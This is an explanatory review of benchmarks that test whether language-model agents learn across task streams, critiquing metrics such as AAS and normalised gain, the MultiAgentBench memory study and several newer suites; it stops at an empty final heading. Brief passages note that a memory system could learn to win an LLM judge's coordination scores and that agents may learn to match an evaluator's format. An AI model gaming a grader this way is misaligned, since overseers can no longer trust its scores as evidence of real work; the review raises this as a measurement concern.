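# Lifelong learning benchmarks for language-model agents: web search, embodied control and personalisation

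## What a lifelong test of agent memory measures

A lifelong benchmark gives an AI agent a stream of tasks, meaning an ordered sequence in which the agent's memory carries over from one task to the next. It measures whether what the agent remembers from earlier tasks helps with later ones. Most agent benchmarks are instead bounded suites, which are fixed sets of separate tasks, each with its own start, end and score. In a bounded suite, testers wipe the agent's memory before every task so that no result depends on another.

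A lifelong test of agent memory measures whether an agent gets better at later tasks because of earlier ones. So far, researchers have tested this mostly on work with code and data. The benchmarks reviewed in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) cover software engineering, signal processing, disease forecasting, database querying, strategic games, demand forecasting, deep research and the prediction of world events, and the paper adds machine-learning research. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) adds office work that people and agents share.

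In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested memory for teams of agents on coding, research and database tasks from the MultiAgentBench suite. Their limitations section lists web search, embodied control and personalisation as important settings that the evaluation did not cover. Embodied control means choosing actions for a body, real or simulated, that moves through a space and handles objects. Personalisation means fitting an agent's behaviour to one user. Other work covers some of these settings. *MemoryArena* (2026) contains search, shopping and travel tasks that run over several sessions, and *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) compares embodied agents with and without a learning phase.

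### Why agents forget, and what they use instead

A language model turns text into more text. A language-model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop: the model reads an instruction and its latest observation, picks an action, and reads the result before picking the next. The action may be a search query, a line of code, a click or a command to a robot's arm. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write one step of the loop as

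a = π(o, m, Q)

where Q is the task, o is what the agent observes at that moment, m is whatever its memory returns, and π is the rule by which the model turns the three into an action a. If the memory is empty, the agent has only the task and the present moment to go on.

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while people use it. What the agent knows about the job is in the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can read at one time. When a session (one continuous stretch of work) ends, that text is lost, and the next session starts with only what the agent's memory system has stored. An agent could also learn by updating the weights after each task, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) says that this takes heavy computation, can damage the model's general abilities, and offers no reliable way to undo an error.

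*CLIN* (2023) gave early evidence that an agent can improve without any change to its weights. Its agent got better over repeated attempts in ScienceWorld, a virtual world with tasks such as growing a plant. Memory from earlier attempts also raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks.

Four kinds of memory system recur in this literature. The simplest is full history, where the agent keeps the whole transcript in its context window until the window fills and the surrounding software has to summarise or cut. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found that full history outperformed dedicated memory systems. However, keeping more history can also hurt performance. In *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), agents were given up to 40 software issues to fix in one session. All three models did worse with a window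 of a million tokens (word fragments), which kept more of the raw history in view, than with one of 200,000. With the larger window, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points lower than when it started fresh on each issue, and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 points lower.

Retrieval keeps records outside the context window and looks up the ones that seem relevant. Mem0, a retrieval system that Asawa and colleagues tested, extracts memories at each step and returns the ten most relevant for the next. A useful record can stay in the store but never be retrieved again because newer entries rank higher. An agent that uses written notes instead keeps a scratchpad and rewrites it as it works. The model has to predict which details will matter later, and any it drops may be permanently lost.

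The last kind, distilled procedures, condenses several past episodes into general advice. In Wu and colleagues' system, software groups episodes with similar lessons, and if a group contains at least two successes, a language model writes a strategy from them. One such procedure tells a team of coding agents to create the first version of the program before any planning or discussion. It was recorded as having 24 successes and 22 failures, but we can't tell whether the advice helped because there is no matching count for the same tasks done without it.

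### Three abilities that share one name

People use "memory" for at least three abilities, and an agent can have one without the others. The first is recalling a fact that someone stated. The second is tracking a changing state, which includes dropping an old record once a new one overrides it. The third is improving a skill through practice.

| Ability | Web search | Household robot | Personal assistant |
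|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a stated fact | Applies the budget that the user gave last week | Fetches the spare key from the drawer the owner named | Avoids nuts because the user mentioned an allergy |
| Tracking a changing state | Drops a saved price after the shop changes it | Looks for the mugs in the dishwasher after someone moves them | Stops suggesting steakhouses once the user turns vegetarian |
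| Improving a skill | Finds papers in an awkward catalogue with fewer queries each time | Spills less after several attempts at pouring | Drafts travel plans that need fewer corrections with each trip |

These abilities call for different tests. To test recall, testers can give the agent a long scripted conversation and ask questions about it. The conversation can also test tracking if something in it changes. But a skill improves only if the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* sorts existing benchmarks along these lines. It classes LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two widely used sets of questions about past dialogues, as evidence of recall and little else, while streams of interactive tasks with feedback can support a claim about learning.

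The same survey divides the path from experience to benefit into four steps: the record must survive, the agent must retrieve it, the model must use it, and the result must improve. A question-and-answer test mostly covers the first two. The later steps do fail in practice. The survey cites work in which models could report that a fact had changed but still gave a final answer that ignored the change.

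*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates memory about the user (goals, preferences, constraints) from memory of the agent's own work. Personalisation relies on the first and embodied skill on the second, so a good result in one is fairly weak evidence of a good result in the other.

### Gain, and why a high score is not enough

To find out what memory contributes, testers run the same agent on the same tasks twice. In the stateful run it keeps its memory from task to task, and in the stateless run they wipe the memory before each task. Asawa and colleagues define the gain on task t as

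gain(t) = stateful score(t) − stateless score(t)

and add it up over the stream. Dividing by the number of tasks gives the mean gain. A hard task is hard in both runs, so its difficulty drops out of the subtraction. To combine tasks with different scoring scales, they also compute a normalised gain from the mean scores:

normalised gain = (stateful mean − stateless mean) / (maximum − stateless mean)

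The denominator of normalised gain is the agent's headroom, the most that memory could have added. If an agent has a stateless mean of 0.40, a stateful mean of 0.55 and a maximum of 1.0, its gain is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 and its headroom is 1.0 − 0.40 = 0.60. Its normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, so memory delivered a quarter of the possible improvement.

A second agent that scores 0.80 in both runs would lead the first by 25 points in an ordinary ranking, even though it learned nothing from the stream. A score that rises over the stream is also weak evidence of learning, because it would rise anyway if the easier tasks came last.

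Repeated success can mislead in a similar way, because an agent without memory can still have a high repeat rate, which is how often an agent that has solved a task solves it again on the next trial. *Learning on the Job* (2026) shows that without memory, when each trial is an independent draw, the expected repeat rate over tasks with pass rates p is Σp² / Σp. For two tasks with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, this is 0.82, although the agent passes only half of its trials. The paper's two no-memory baselines had repeat rates of 0.61 and 0.70 but passed only 6.4% and 24.8% of trials.

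Gain can also be negative. When Froger and colleagues ran ordinary assistant and coding tasks in one long session, DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower on average than it did from fresh starts, while GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 stayed close to their baselines. One agent had written a script that fetched a user's contacts but stopped at 130 records. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks with the limit still in place. Scripts with such a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. The comparison is observational, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

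That script also shows how broad the term "stateful" can be, since the agent carried over its conversation, its files and the state of its apps. When all three are tested together, it is unclear which one produced a gain or loss. Finding the cause requires further runs, such as one with full history only, or one that gives the stateless agent the same amount of computation.

Normalised gain can be misleading near the ceiling. An agent that improves from 0.95 to 0.97 gets a normalised gain of 0.40, well above the 0.25 in the example, even though a two-point difference could easily be noise. It makes sense to read normalised gain alongside the plain gain and the stateless score.

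### Transfer and forgetting

Older research on neural networks, which learn by changing their weights, supplied a second set of measures. Write R(i, j) for the score on task j after the learner has gone through the first i tasks, and b(j) for its score on task j before any of them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, define two averages over a stream of T tasks:

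forward transfer = average of R(j−1, j) − b(j), for j = 2 to T

backward transfer = average of R(T, j) − R(j, j), for j = 1 to T−1

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on a task the learner has not yet seen. Backward transfer is the effect of later tasks on one it has already seen, and a large negative value is called catastrophic forgetting. In the 2017 paper, the baseline b(j) is the accuracy of a network with random weights. A language model is already capable before the first task, so the natural baseline for an agent is its stateless score. Forward transfer is then the agent's gain over this baseline, averaged across all tasks except the first, when its memory is still empty.

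Others chose baselines closer to the stateless run. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) subtracts the accuracy of a separate network that trained on the one task alone. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, trained a simulated robot arm on 20 tasks in turn and compared whole learning curves. If A is the average success rate while the arm learns a task within the sequence, and A₀ the same average when it learns that task from scratch, then

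forward transfer = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

This has the same form as normalised gain, but it rewards learning a task faster, and an agent in a stream often gets only one attempt at a task.

Forgetting depends on which past score counts as the reference. Backward transfer uses the score straight after the task. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, use the best score so far:

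forgetting of task j after k tasks = highest earlier R(l, j) − R(k, j)

In the paper's example, a learner's accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as it works through four tasks. The loss is 0.2 by the older measure, which counts the drop from the initial accuracy, and 0.3 by the paper's measure, which counts the drop from the peak.

An agent with fixed weights cannot forget in quite the sense meant in that work, because wiping its memory restores the ability it had without memory. But it can lose the benefit of experience when newer records crowd out a useful one or a bad lesson overrides a good one. Detecting this requires retesting old tasks, and filling in every value of R for a stream of 40 tasks would take 1,600 task runs.

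*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires less testing because it follows a single probe task. The agent attempts the probe first with an empty memory, again after five tasks chosen to help with it, and then at intervals during 100 further tasks. The probe attempts never enter its memory. Forward transfer is the average later probe score minus the first score. *PATH-Bench* splits backward transfer into two averages, one of rises above the second probe score and one of falls below it, and calls the falls forgetting.

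One of their results shows how much a single figure can leave out. They gave a retrieval system called HippoRAG-v2 a series of coding tasks, most of them chosen because they tended to interfere with the probe. Its forward transfer was 7.03 points, which alone would suggest successful learning. Its rises averaged 5.99 points and its falls 16.15. Together, these figures put the probe score about 17 points above its cold start after the five helpful tasks, but it averaged about 10 points lower over the rest of the stream.

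## MultiAgentBench used as a memory test

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how well teams of language-model agents work together. Its tasks are independent of one another, and the paper lists memory mechanisms among the topics for future experiments. Wu and colleagues ran the tasks from three of the suite's six scenarios in sequence and let the agents keep their stored memories between tasks. They report that memory improved performance over long sequences. The value of that result depends a good deal on how the suite scores a task.

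### Six scenarios and their scores

The agents share a goal in four of the scenarios and compete in the other two. Zhu and colleagues say they created 100 test cases for each shared-goal task.

| Scenario | What the agents do | What the task score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Write a research proposal that answers five set questions | An LLM judge's ratings of innovation, safety and feasibility |
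| Coding | Write a program together | Ratings for following instructions, running without errors, consistency and quality |
| Database | Work out which of five faults is slowing a database | How often one of two guesses is right |
| Minecraft | Build a structure from a written plan | Share of blocks with the right type, position and orientation |
| Werewolf | Play villagers who try to expose hidden werewolves | Daily goals met and games won |
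| Bargaining | Negotiate over a product, two buyers against two sellers | An LLM judge's ratings of strategy, progress and interaction |

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another agent's work. The paper's main text lists coding among the scenarios scored by rules, but the appendix describes five-point ratings that cover qualities such as clear logic and good documentation. These ratings require judgement, so only the database, Minecraft and Werewolf scores clearly come from rules.

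The database rule is lenient. Zhu and colleagues allow two guesses because the faults overlap (fetching a lot of data requires inserting it first), and an agent picking two of the five causes at random would be right 40% of the time. Two of the five models they first tested scored below that. The appendix describes 50 database samples, but the main text reports 100.

Alongside the task score, a language model watches for milestones, such as a first complete draft of a proposal, and notes which agents contributed. With N agents, M milestones and n(j) milestones credited to agent j, the suite's performance indicator is

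KPI = (n(1) + n(2) + … + n(N)) / (N × M)

In the research scenario, the prompt limits credit to the top two or three contributors. A team of seven therefore cannot score above 3/7, or 0.43, while a team of three can reach 1. Zhu and colleagues found that the indicator fell as teams grew and attributed this to the difficulty of collaborating, but the limit on credited contributors may explain some of the fall.

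The coordination score is the average of two more ratings from the judge, one for communication and one for planning. The suite rescales both this score and the task score to a maximum of 100. A team can score high on coordination and still do very badly at the task. In Minecraft, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest coordination score of the five models, 75.00, but a task score of 0.21. Fewer than half of the commands it issued were executable.

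Zhu and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with people's in one scenario, Werewolf. Six annotators rated communication and planning in 60 tasks, with two annotators per task, and their average ratings for each model were mostly close to the judge's. The text gives the largest gap in communication as 0.38 on the five-point scale, but the paper's table shows a gap of 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini, which people rated 3.61 and the judge 3.00. That is 12 points on the 100-point scale. The comparison did not cover task scores or any of the three scenarios that Wu and colleagues later used. Wu and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge instead of GPT-4o, so the agreement in Werewolf is weak support for their numbers.

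Minecraft is the part of the suite closest to embodied control. The agents move through a simulated space, fetch blocks from a chest and place them, using text commands such as "navigate to" and "place block". Zhu and colleagues made the task easier by supplying all the materials and removing hostile creatures. Even so, the three Llama models scored between 0.21 and 9.15, and the best model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 33.60. These are old models, and today's would probably do better. Wu and colleagues left out Minecraft without giving a reason. They say they left out Werewolf and Bargaining because their memory system is for teams that cooperate, but that doesn't explain leaving out Minecraft, which is a cooperative building task.

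### From separate tasks to a stream

Wu and colleagues ran 100 tasks in sequence for each of the coding, research and database domains. They kept MultiAgentBench's task texts, agent roles and rules, and changed only the memory. The comparison is therefore clean, but the tasks were not designed so that earlier ones would teach something useful for later ones.

LLMA-Mem is a memory system with three parts. Episodic memory records each task's description, team, actions and outcome, along with one to three lessons that a language model writes afterwards. Procedural memory holds general strategies that the system distils from those records. Transactive memory holds each agent's success rate, estimates of its skill at different kinds of task, and notes on which teams suit which work. Agents can each keep a private store, share a single one, or keep episodic memory private while sharing procedural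 memory. The main results use private stores.

At the start of a task, an agent looks for a relevant procedure and falls back on past episodes if it finds none. The system ranks each stored item m against the current task q by

score(m, q) = relevance(m, q) + importance(m)

Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the two texts. Importance is the success rate of a procedure, or the task score of an episode. The system puts both terms on a common scale before adding them, so a strategy with a better record can rank above one that fits the task more closely but has a poor record. The top three items go into the agent's prompt.

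Every five tasks, the system consolidates its successful episodes into new procedures. The environment reports success directly for database tasks but not for coding or research, so Wu and colleagues count a coding or research task as a success when the average of its task score and coordination score reaches 0.60 out of 1.

The judge's scores are the final result, and they also determine which experiences the memory treats as worth copying. Suppose a team earns 0.50 for its program and 0.72 for coordination. The average is 0.61, so the episode counts as a success. A team with a better program, at 0.70, but a coordination score of 0.45 averages 0.575 and fails. A memory system built on these labels can learn to produce conversations that the judge scores highly. If the scores then go up, we can't tell how much of the rise comes from better work.

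The threshold is also harder to reach in some scenarios than in others. The average coding task falls short of it for all four models, with or without memory, while the average research task passes for three of the four.

Wu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-next-80B and Qwen3-32B with no memory (the stateless run) and with each of three memory systems. The systems were LLMA-Mem; the memory that comes with MARBLE, the software on which the suite runs; and A-Mem, which keeps a network of linked notes and revises them as new ones arrive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge, so it scored its own output in a quarter of the runs. Any bias towards its own output would affect its standing against the other models more than the comparison between its own runs with and without memory.

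### The Average of AS

Wu and colleagues report two measures of learning, both based on S(t), the average of the task score and the coordination score on task t. The first starts from a running mean, AS(t), which is the average of all scores up to task t. They then average the running means over the whole stream of T tasks and call the result the Average of AS, or AAS:

AS(t) = (S(1) + … + S(t)) / t

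AAS = (AS(1) + … + AS(T)) / T

AAS gives early scores more weight than late ones because they enter more of the running means. An agent that scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four tasks has running means of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and an AAS of 0.35. An agent with the same scores in reverse has running means of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and an AAS of 0.65. Both agents average 0.5 overall, but the one that got worse has a much higher AAS.

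In a longer stream the imbalance is severe. The weight on task i is

w(i) = (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/T) / T

With 100 tasks, the first task has a weight of 5.2% and the last has 0.01%. The first half of the stream accounts for 84% of the total weight, and the first five tasks account for about a fifth. Those five tasks come before LLMA-Mem's first scheduled consolidation, so it could not yet have written any procedures.

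Subtracting the no-memory AAS leaves this problem in place, because the difference is an average of the gains on each task, weighted in the same way. Improvements late in the stream, when a memory system has the most experience to draw on, still count least.

The other measure is cumulative gain, which Wu and colleagues call CMA. It adds up the gain in S from the first task to the current one, weighting all tasks equally. CMA is a much better measure than AAS, but the paper reports it mostly as curves for selected settings and uses AAS in its main table.

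### Gains and losses in the main table

That table also lists the average task score and average coordination score in each setting. The mean of the two is the plain average of S over the stream. The last column below compares LLMA-Mem with the no-memory baseline on this average.

| Model | Environment | No memory, AAS | LLMA-Mem, AAS | Best other memory system, AAS | Change in AAS | Change in plain average |
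|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Coding | 53.42 | 54.02 | 53.99 (MARBLE) | +0.60 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Research | 76.94 | 77.77 | 78.37 (MARBLE) | +0.83 | −1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Database | 77.35 | 78.52 | 75.70 (MARBLE) | +1.17 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Coding | 52.26 | 53.46 | 50.86 (MARBLE) | +1.20 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Research | 65.94 | 71.86 | 68.43 (MARBLE) | +5.92 | +3.4 |
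| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Database | 75.55 | 76.20 | 72.62 (MARBLE) | +0.65 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | Coding | 52.85 | 53.12 | 52.90 (A-Mem) | +0.27 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | Research | 50.13 | 49.54 | 57.67 (A-Mem) | −0.59 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | Database | 67.61 | 69.98 | 71.38 (A-Mem) | +2.37 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Coding | 48.01 | 49.43 | 47.66 (A-Mem) | +1.42 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Research | 72.06 | 73.50 | 70.82 (A-Mem) | +1.44 | +1.0 |
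| Qwen3-32B | Database | 67.87 | 71.06 | 71.20 (A-Mem) | +3.19 | +4.8 |

Wu and colleagues say in their introduction that LLMA-Mem beats the no-memory baseline "in all model-environment settings". Measured by AAS, it does so in 11 of the 12 settings, and they acknowledge the exception in their results section. LLMA-Mem has the highest AAS of any system in eight settings, A-Mem in three and MARBLE's memory in one. Some of these margins are tiny, such as LLMA-Mem's lead of 0.03 points over MARBLE on coding with Claude.

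Still, LLMA-Mem fared better than its rivals. MARBLE's memory did worse than no memory in seven settings and A-Mem did worse in six, so adding a memory system to these teams was about as likely to hurt as to help.

The largest gain, 5.92 points for DeepSeek on research, came from coordination, where the score rose from 58.46 to 65.63. The judge's task score for the proposals slipped from 75.53 to 75.10, so the agents may well have worked together more smoothly without producing better proposals. Qwen3-32B had a similar result on database tasks, where its coordination score rose by 10.11 points and its accuracy fell by 0.59.

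The plain average also puts DeepSeek's research gain at 3.4 points, well below the 5.92 given by AAS. The paper's cumulative gain supports the lower figure, ending at 321.8 after 100 tasks, or 3.2 points per task. For AAS to be so much higher, the advantage must have been larger early in the stream than late, the opposite of what we would expect from a team that keeps learning.

Qwen3-next-80B on research is the reverse case. This is the one setting where AAS fell, and Wu and colleagues explain the fall by poorer coordination. But the coordination score dropped by only 1.90 points while the task score rose by 10.67, so the plain average went up by 4.4. AAS can only have fallen because the team did worse than the baseline on early tasks and better on later ones. So the single result that the paper treats as a failure has the shape that learning should have. (With one run it could also be luck.)

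With the plain average, the change goes from positive to negative in three other settings. LLMA-Mem then scores higher than no memory in nine of the 12 settings, with a mean advantage of about 1.4 points across all 12.

These recalculated figures are approximate because some runs seem to be missing from the averages. If the database score is the percentage of correct diagnoses, as in the original suite, 100 tasks can only produce whole numbers, but several reported scores, such as 69.39 and 71.59, are fractional.

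### One run, one order

Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs, error bars or alternative task orders, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of one or two points is more than noise. As a rough estimate for the database tasks, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on 100 independent tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The largest change in database accuracy that LLMA-Mem made for any model was 1.41 points.

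The paper's tests of alternative settings suggest that the coding scores may be noisy. With Qwen3-32B, Wu and colleagues tried consolidating every 2, 5, 10 and 20 tasks, and got AAS values of 45.07, 49.43, 46.87 and 47.30. They conclude that five is a good compromise, but the same model scored 48.01 with no memory, so three of the four intervals did worse than the baseline. The mixed arrangement of private and shared stores also fell below it, at 46.92. Either the method is very sensitive to its settings or scores vary by a couple of points by chance, and we can't tell which from a single run of each setting.

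The main results use the best of these settings, an interval of five with private stores. If Wu and colleagues chose it after seeing these scores, some of the 1.42-point gain for Qwen3-32B on coding comes from selecting the highest-scoring setting.

The effect of task order should be tested separately by shuffling the tasks and running the stream several times. An agent that meets a broadly useful task early can benefit for the rest of the stream, and one that draws a bad lesson from an early task may keep it for just as long. Task order matters even more with AAS because it also determines which tasks get nearly all the weight.

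The token savings are larger and look more robust. LLMA-Mem used fewer tokens than both rival memory systems in every setting because it inserts short procedures into the prompt, while the others insert long records. Wu and colleagues report reductions of 19.4% to 171.7%. A reduction can't exceed 100%, so these figures presumably give the rivals' extra tokens as a percentage of LLMA-Mem's total, in which case the largest saving is about 63%. Wu and colleagues also mention a case of 14.5%, which is below their stated minimum.

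### Team size

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of agents on 16 research tasks, each with enough work for a team of at least seven. All these runs used LLMA-Mem, with consolidation every three tasks.

| Model | AAS, 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | Task score, 1 agent | Task score, 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.78 | 58.96 | 62.57 | 62.21 | 77.08 | 78.22 |
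| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.01 | 54.48 | 57.76 | 58.79 | 72.08 | 73.33 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 35.59 | 34.47 | 43.27 | 55.05 | 60.95 | 75.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.22 | 59.21 | 58.45 | 60.98 | 72.31 | 71.67 |

The paper highlights cases where a smaller team wins and argues that a small team can come out ahead through stronger lifelong learning. For example, five Claude agents beat seven by 0.36 points, and three Qwen3-32B agents beat five by 0.76. In a stream of 16 tasks, the first three carry 48% of the weight in AAS, so nearly half of each score comes from tasks before the first consolidation.

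A bigger gap in the design is the lack of a stateless run at any team size. Scores rose over the sequence for every team, but without a baseline at each size we can compare only how well the teams performed, not how much they learned.

The comparison may also be unfair to agents working alone. Under the suite's rules, a team that exchanges no messages gets zero for communication, which is half of the coordination score, so a lone agent can't get more than 50 for coordination. The four lone agents scored between 40.71 and 49.58, which fits that cap.

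Teams of seven agents scored little more than a point higher than a single agent with Claude and DeepSeek, and slightly lower with Qwen3-32B. They used five to seven times as many tokens per task. Only Qwen3-next-80B produced clearly better proposals with a larger team.

### What the suite does well, and what it leaves out

Starting each task afresh still suits MultiAgentBench's original purpose, because a crash or a foolish decision affects only one score. Testers can rerun a single failed task, run many tasks at once, or repeat one ten times to see how much the result varies. The tasks are the same for every model, so testers can compare new models with older ones.

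In *MASEval*, Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) ran two MultiAgentBench scenarios, research and bargaining, with three recent mid-priced models in each of three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools and teammates). On research, switching frameworks changed the completion rate by 5.6 percentage points on average, and switching models changed it by 3.8. They could separate the two effects because nothing carried over from task to task. Completion rates ranged from 92% to 100%, so memory could add little on that measure, though the quality of the proposals may still have room to improve.

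Scores are comparable only if everyone runs the same software. MASEval's developers say in their *MultiAgentBench* documentation that they use a bug-fixed copy of the original code and have not yet validated its results against the original. They list Minecraft as untested and note that their version cannot fix the random seed for MARBLE's own agents, so two identical runs can give different results. This variation is tolerable when tasks are independent, because the errors tend to average out, but in a stream, a chance failure on one task can be stored in memory and affect many later tasks.

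Wu and colleagues say they did not examine "other important lifelong scenarios such as web search, embodied control, or personalization", or the quality of the memory itself, including whether stored records were out of date.

The study does not directly measure any of the three settings. Agents in the research scenario can look up papers and fetch web pages, but the judge marks the proposal they write, and a team that searches badly can still write a good one. The suite's Minecraft tasks involve a simplified form of embodied control, but the study skipped them. The suite does not cover personalisation, because the agents talk only to one another and no task includes a user whose preferences they could learn.

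## Task sequences built to require learning

If a memory system produces no gain on a stream of independent tasks, like those Wu and colleagues used, the system may be poor or there may have been nothing to learn. Other researchers have built streams that remove this ambiguity. Some choose tasks that share skills, some hide facts in the environment that an agent can discover only by working in it, and some control whether earlier tasks help or hinder later ones.

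### Shared skills and a fixed order

*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,396 tasks. In 500, the agent queries or edits a database. In another 500, it runs commands on a Linux system, and in the remaining 396 it looks up facts in a knowledge graph (a store of entities and the relations between them). Each task has a list of the skills it needs. The 22 database skills include nesting one query inside another, and the 29 operating-system skills are individual commands, such as the one for copying a file.

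Two tasks are related to the extent that their skills overlap. If a is the share of the first task's skills that the second task also needs, and b is the same share for the second task, then

relatedness = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose one task needs four skills, another needs eight, and they have two in common. The shared skills are half of the first task's skills (a = 0.5) and a quarter of the second's (b = 0.25), which gives a relatedness of 0.33. Zheng and colleagues made rare skills more likely to be selected and ensured that every database skill appeared at least 20 times, so an agent that learns a skill early will probably need it again.

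In LifelongAgentBench, the agent works through the tasks one at a time in a fixed order. Earlier suites such as WebArena and AgentBench run many tasks in parallel to save time, so the agent can't carry experience from one task to the next. Each database task in LifelongAgentBench starts with a new table, and each operating-system task starts with a new copy of Linux. Leftover files can't help the agent, so any gain has to come from its memory.

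That memory was simple. Before each task, the software put transcripts of the agent's most recent successes into the prompt, a method called experience replay. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, the success rates were:

| Past successes in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Operating system | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
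| Knowledge graph | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.33 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |

These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, because sixteen knowledge-graph transcripts came to about 56,000 tokens, which would fit easily into a current model's context window. The fall in the operating-system score is more interesting because the hardware could handle the prompts, yet the agent did no better with 32 past successes in the prompt than with none.

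The small Llama model's large gain on the database tasks may have come mainly from learning how to format and submit its answers, since Zheng and colleagues list format violations among the common failures. The tasks require ordinary database skills that a better model already has. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model of the same family, scored 0.81 without seeing any past successes. Replay still helped it, raising its score to 0.90. Qwen2.5-32B, however, started at 0.82 and did worse with every amount of replay, falling to 0.71 with four examples. Sharing skills makes two tasks related, but it doesn't ensure that the agent has anything left to learn.

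Zheng and colleagues also split the transcripts into groups, ran the model once per group and took a vote. With 16 transcripts, this raised the small Llama's database score from 0.61 to 0.75. The 0.61 is from a different table, where the same setting scored 14 points lower than in the table above, so small differences in these results mean little. Taking the majority of 16 answers might have helped even without memory, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test this.

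### What a stream needs before it can measure learning

Asawa and colleagues set three conditions for admitting a stream of tasks to Continual Learning Bench. First, an agent must start well below the maximum score, and what it lacks must be specific to that stream, so that a better-trained model would lack it too. Second, the tasks must share a structure that the agent isn't told about but can work out. Third, early tasks must give feedback, such as error messages or failed tests, that helps with later ones.

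Two of the authors reviewed each proposed stream, and two or three experts in the field then judged whether the work was realistic and whether agents should get better at it with experience. Six streams passed.

| Stream | Length | What the agent can discover | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database exploration | 40 questions | How an unfamiliar database names and stores things | Share of the query budget left after a correct answer |
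| Codebase adaptation | 19 bug reports | Where the relevant code and tests are | Share of the step budget left after a working fix |
| Spectrum monitoring | 90 radio scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Overlap between reported and true channels |
| Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed strategy | Average profit per hand |
| Sales prediction | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates of groups of products | Accuracy of the forecast |
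| Cohort studies | 20 datasets | What drives survival from a fictional disease | Improvement on a naive estimate |

Asawa and colleagues argue that chaining tasks from ordinary benchmarks cannot meet these conditions. The designers of those benchmarks want varied, independent tasks, so the tasks share little hidden structure. They also want to test what a model learned in training, so a strong enough model can do well from the first task.

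The argument is a little too strong, because their own codebase stream consists of bug reports from SWE-bench, a standard coding benchmark. They made the reports usable by choosing consecutive ones from within a year, taking them from only two projects, and rewarding quick fixes, so that even a model that can fix every bug has room to improve. The codebase stream was still one of the weaker ones, and four of the 12 systems they tested did worse on it with memory than without.

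In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built five streams of 100 tasks almost entirely from existing benchmarks. They used a language model to identify which tasks might help with others, and an algorithm to put the easier and more widely useful ones first. Keeping memory raised the average score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and domain, by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Agents can improve over a chain of ordinary tasks, but it is harder to tell what they learned. In ContinualSkillBench, agents saw the evaluator's feedback after every task. On the short-answer healthcare tasks, the share of GPT-5.3-Codex's answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 32% to 86%. Some of that gain could come from better medical reasoning, and some from learning to write answers in the form the evaluator accepts. It is much clearer what there is to learn in a database with made-up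 column names.

### A database that changes halfway

The database stream shows how the three conditions work together. The agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews in three categories without being told how the database is organised. Column names are cryptic ("prc" for price). Prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for the other two categories. One category has no table of product attributes, so a query that works for the others fails there.

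For each question the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries. A correct answer scores

1 − queries used / 15

and a wrong answer scores zero. An agent that needs three queries to find the right column gets 0.80. If it remembers the column next time and needs only one, it gets 0.93.

After question 20, the database is migrated, and some of what an agent remembers about its layout becomes misleading. This is an example of drift, a change in the world that makes some stored memories false. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column remains, so an agent relying on memory can run its old query without an error and report an outdated price. A new column for verified purchases is only 70% filled. The attributes table for musical instruments gets the suffix "legacy" and loses some of its rows, and a new table replaces it.

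Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best here. It scored 22.1 points out of 40 when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single long conversation that it summarised as it went, compared with 8.2 when it started each question fresh. That gain was 44% of its headroom. Mem0, the retrieval system, raised GPT-5.4's score from 4.3 to 17.2, while full history raised the same model's score from 5.5 to 13.9. These totals combine the questions before and after the migration, so they don't show how well each system recovered from it.

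### Full history against dedicated memory systems

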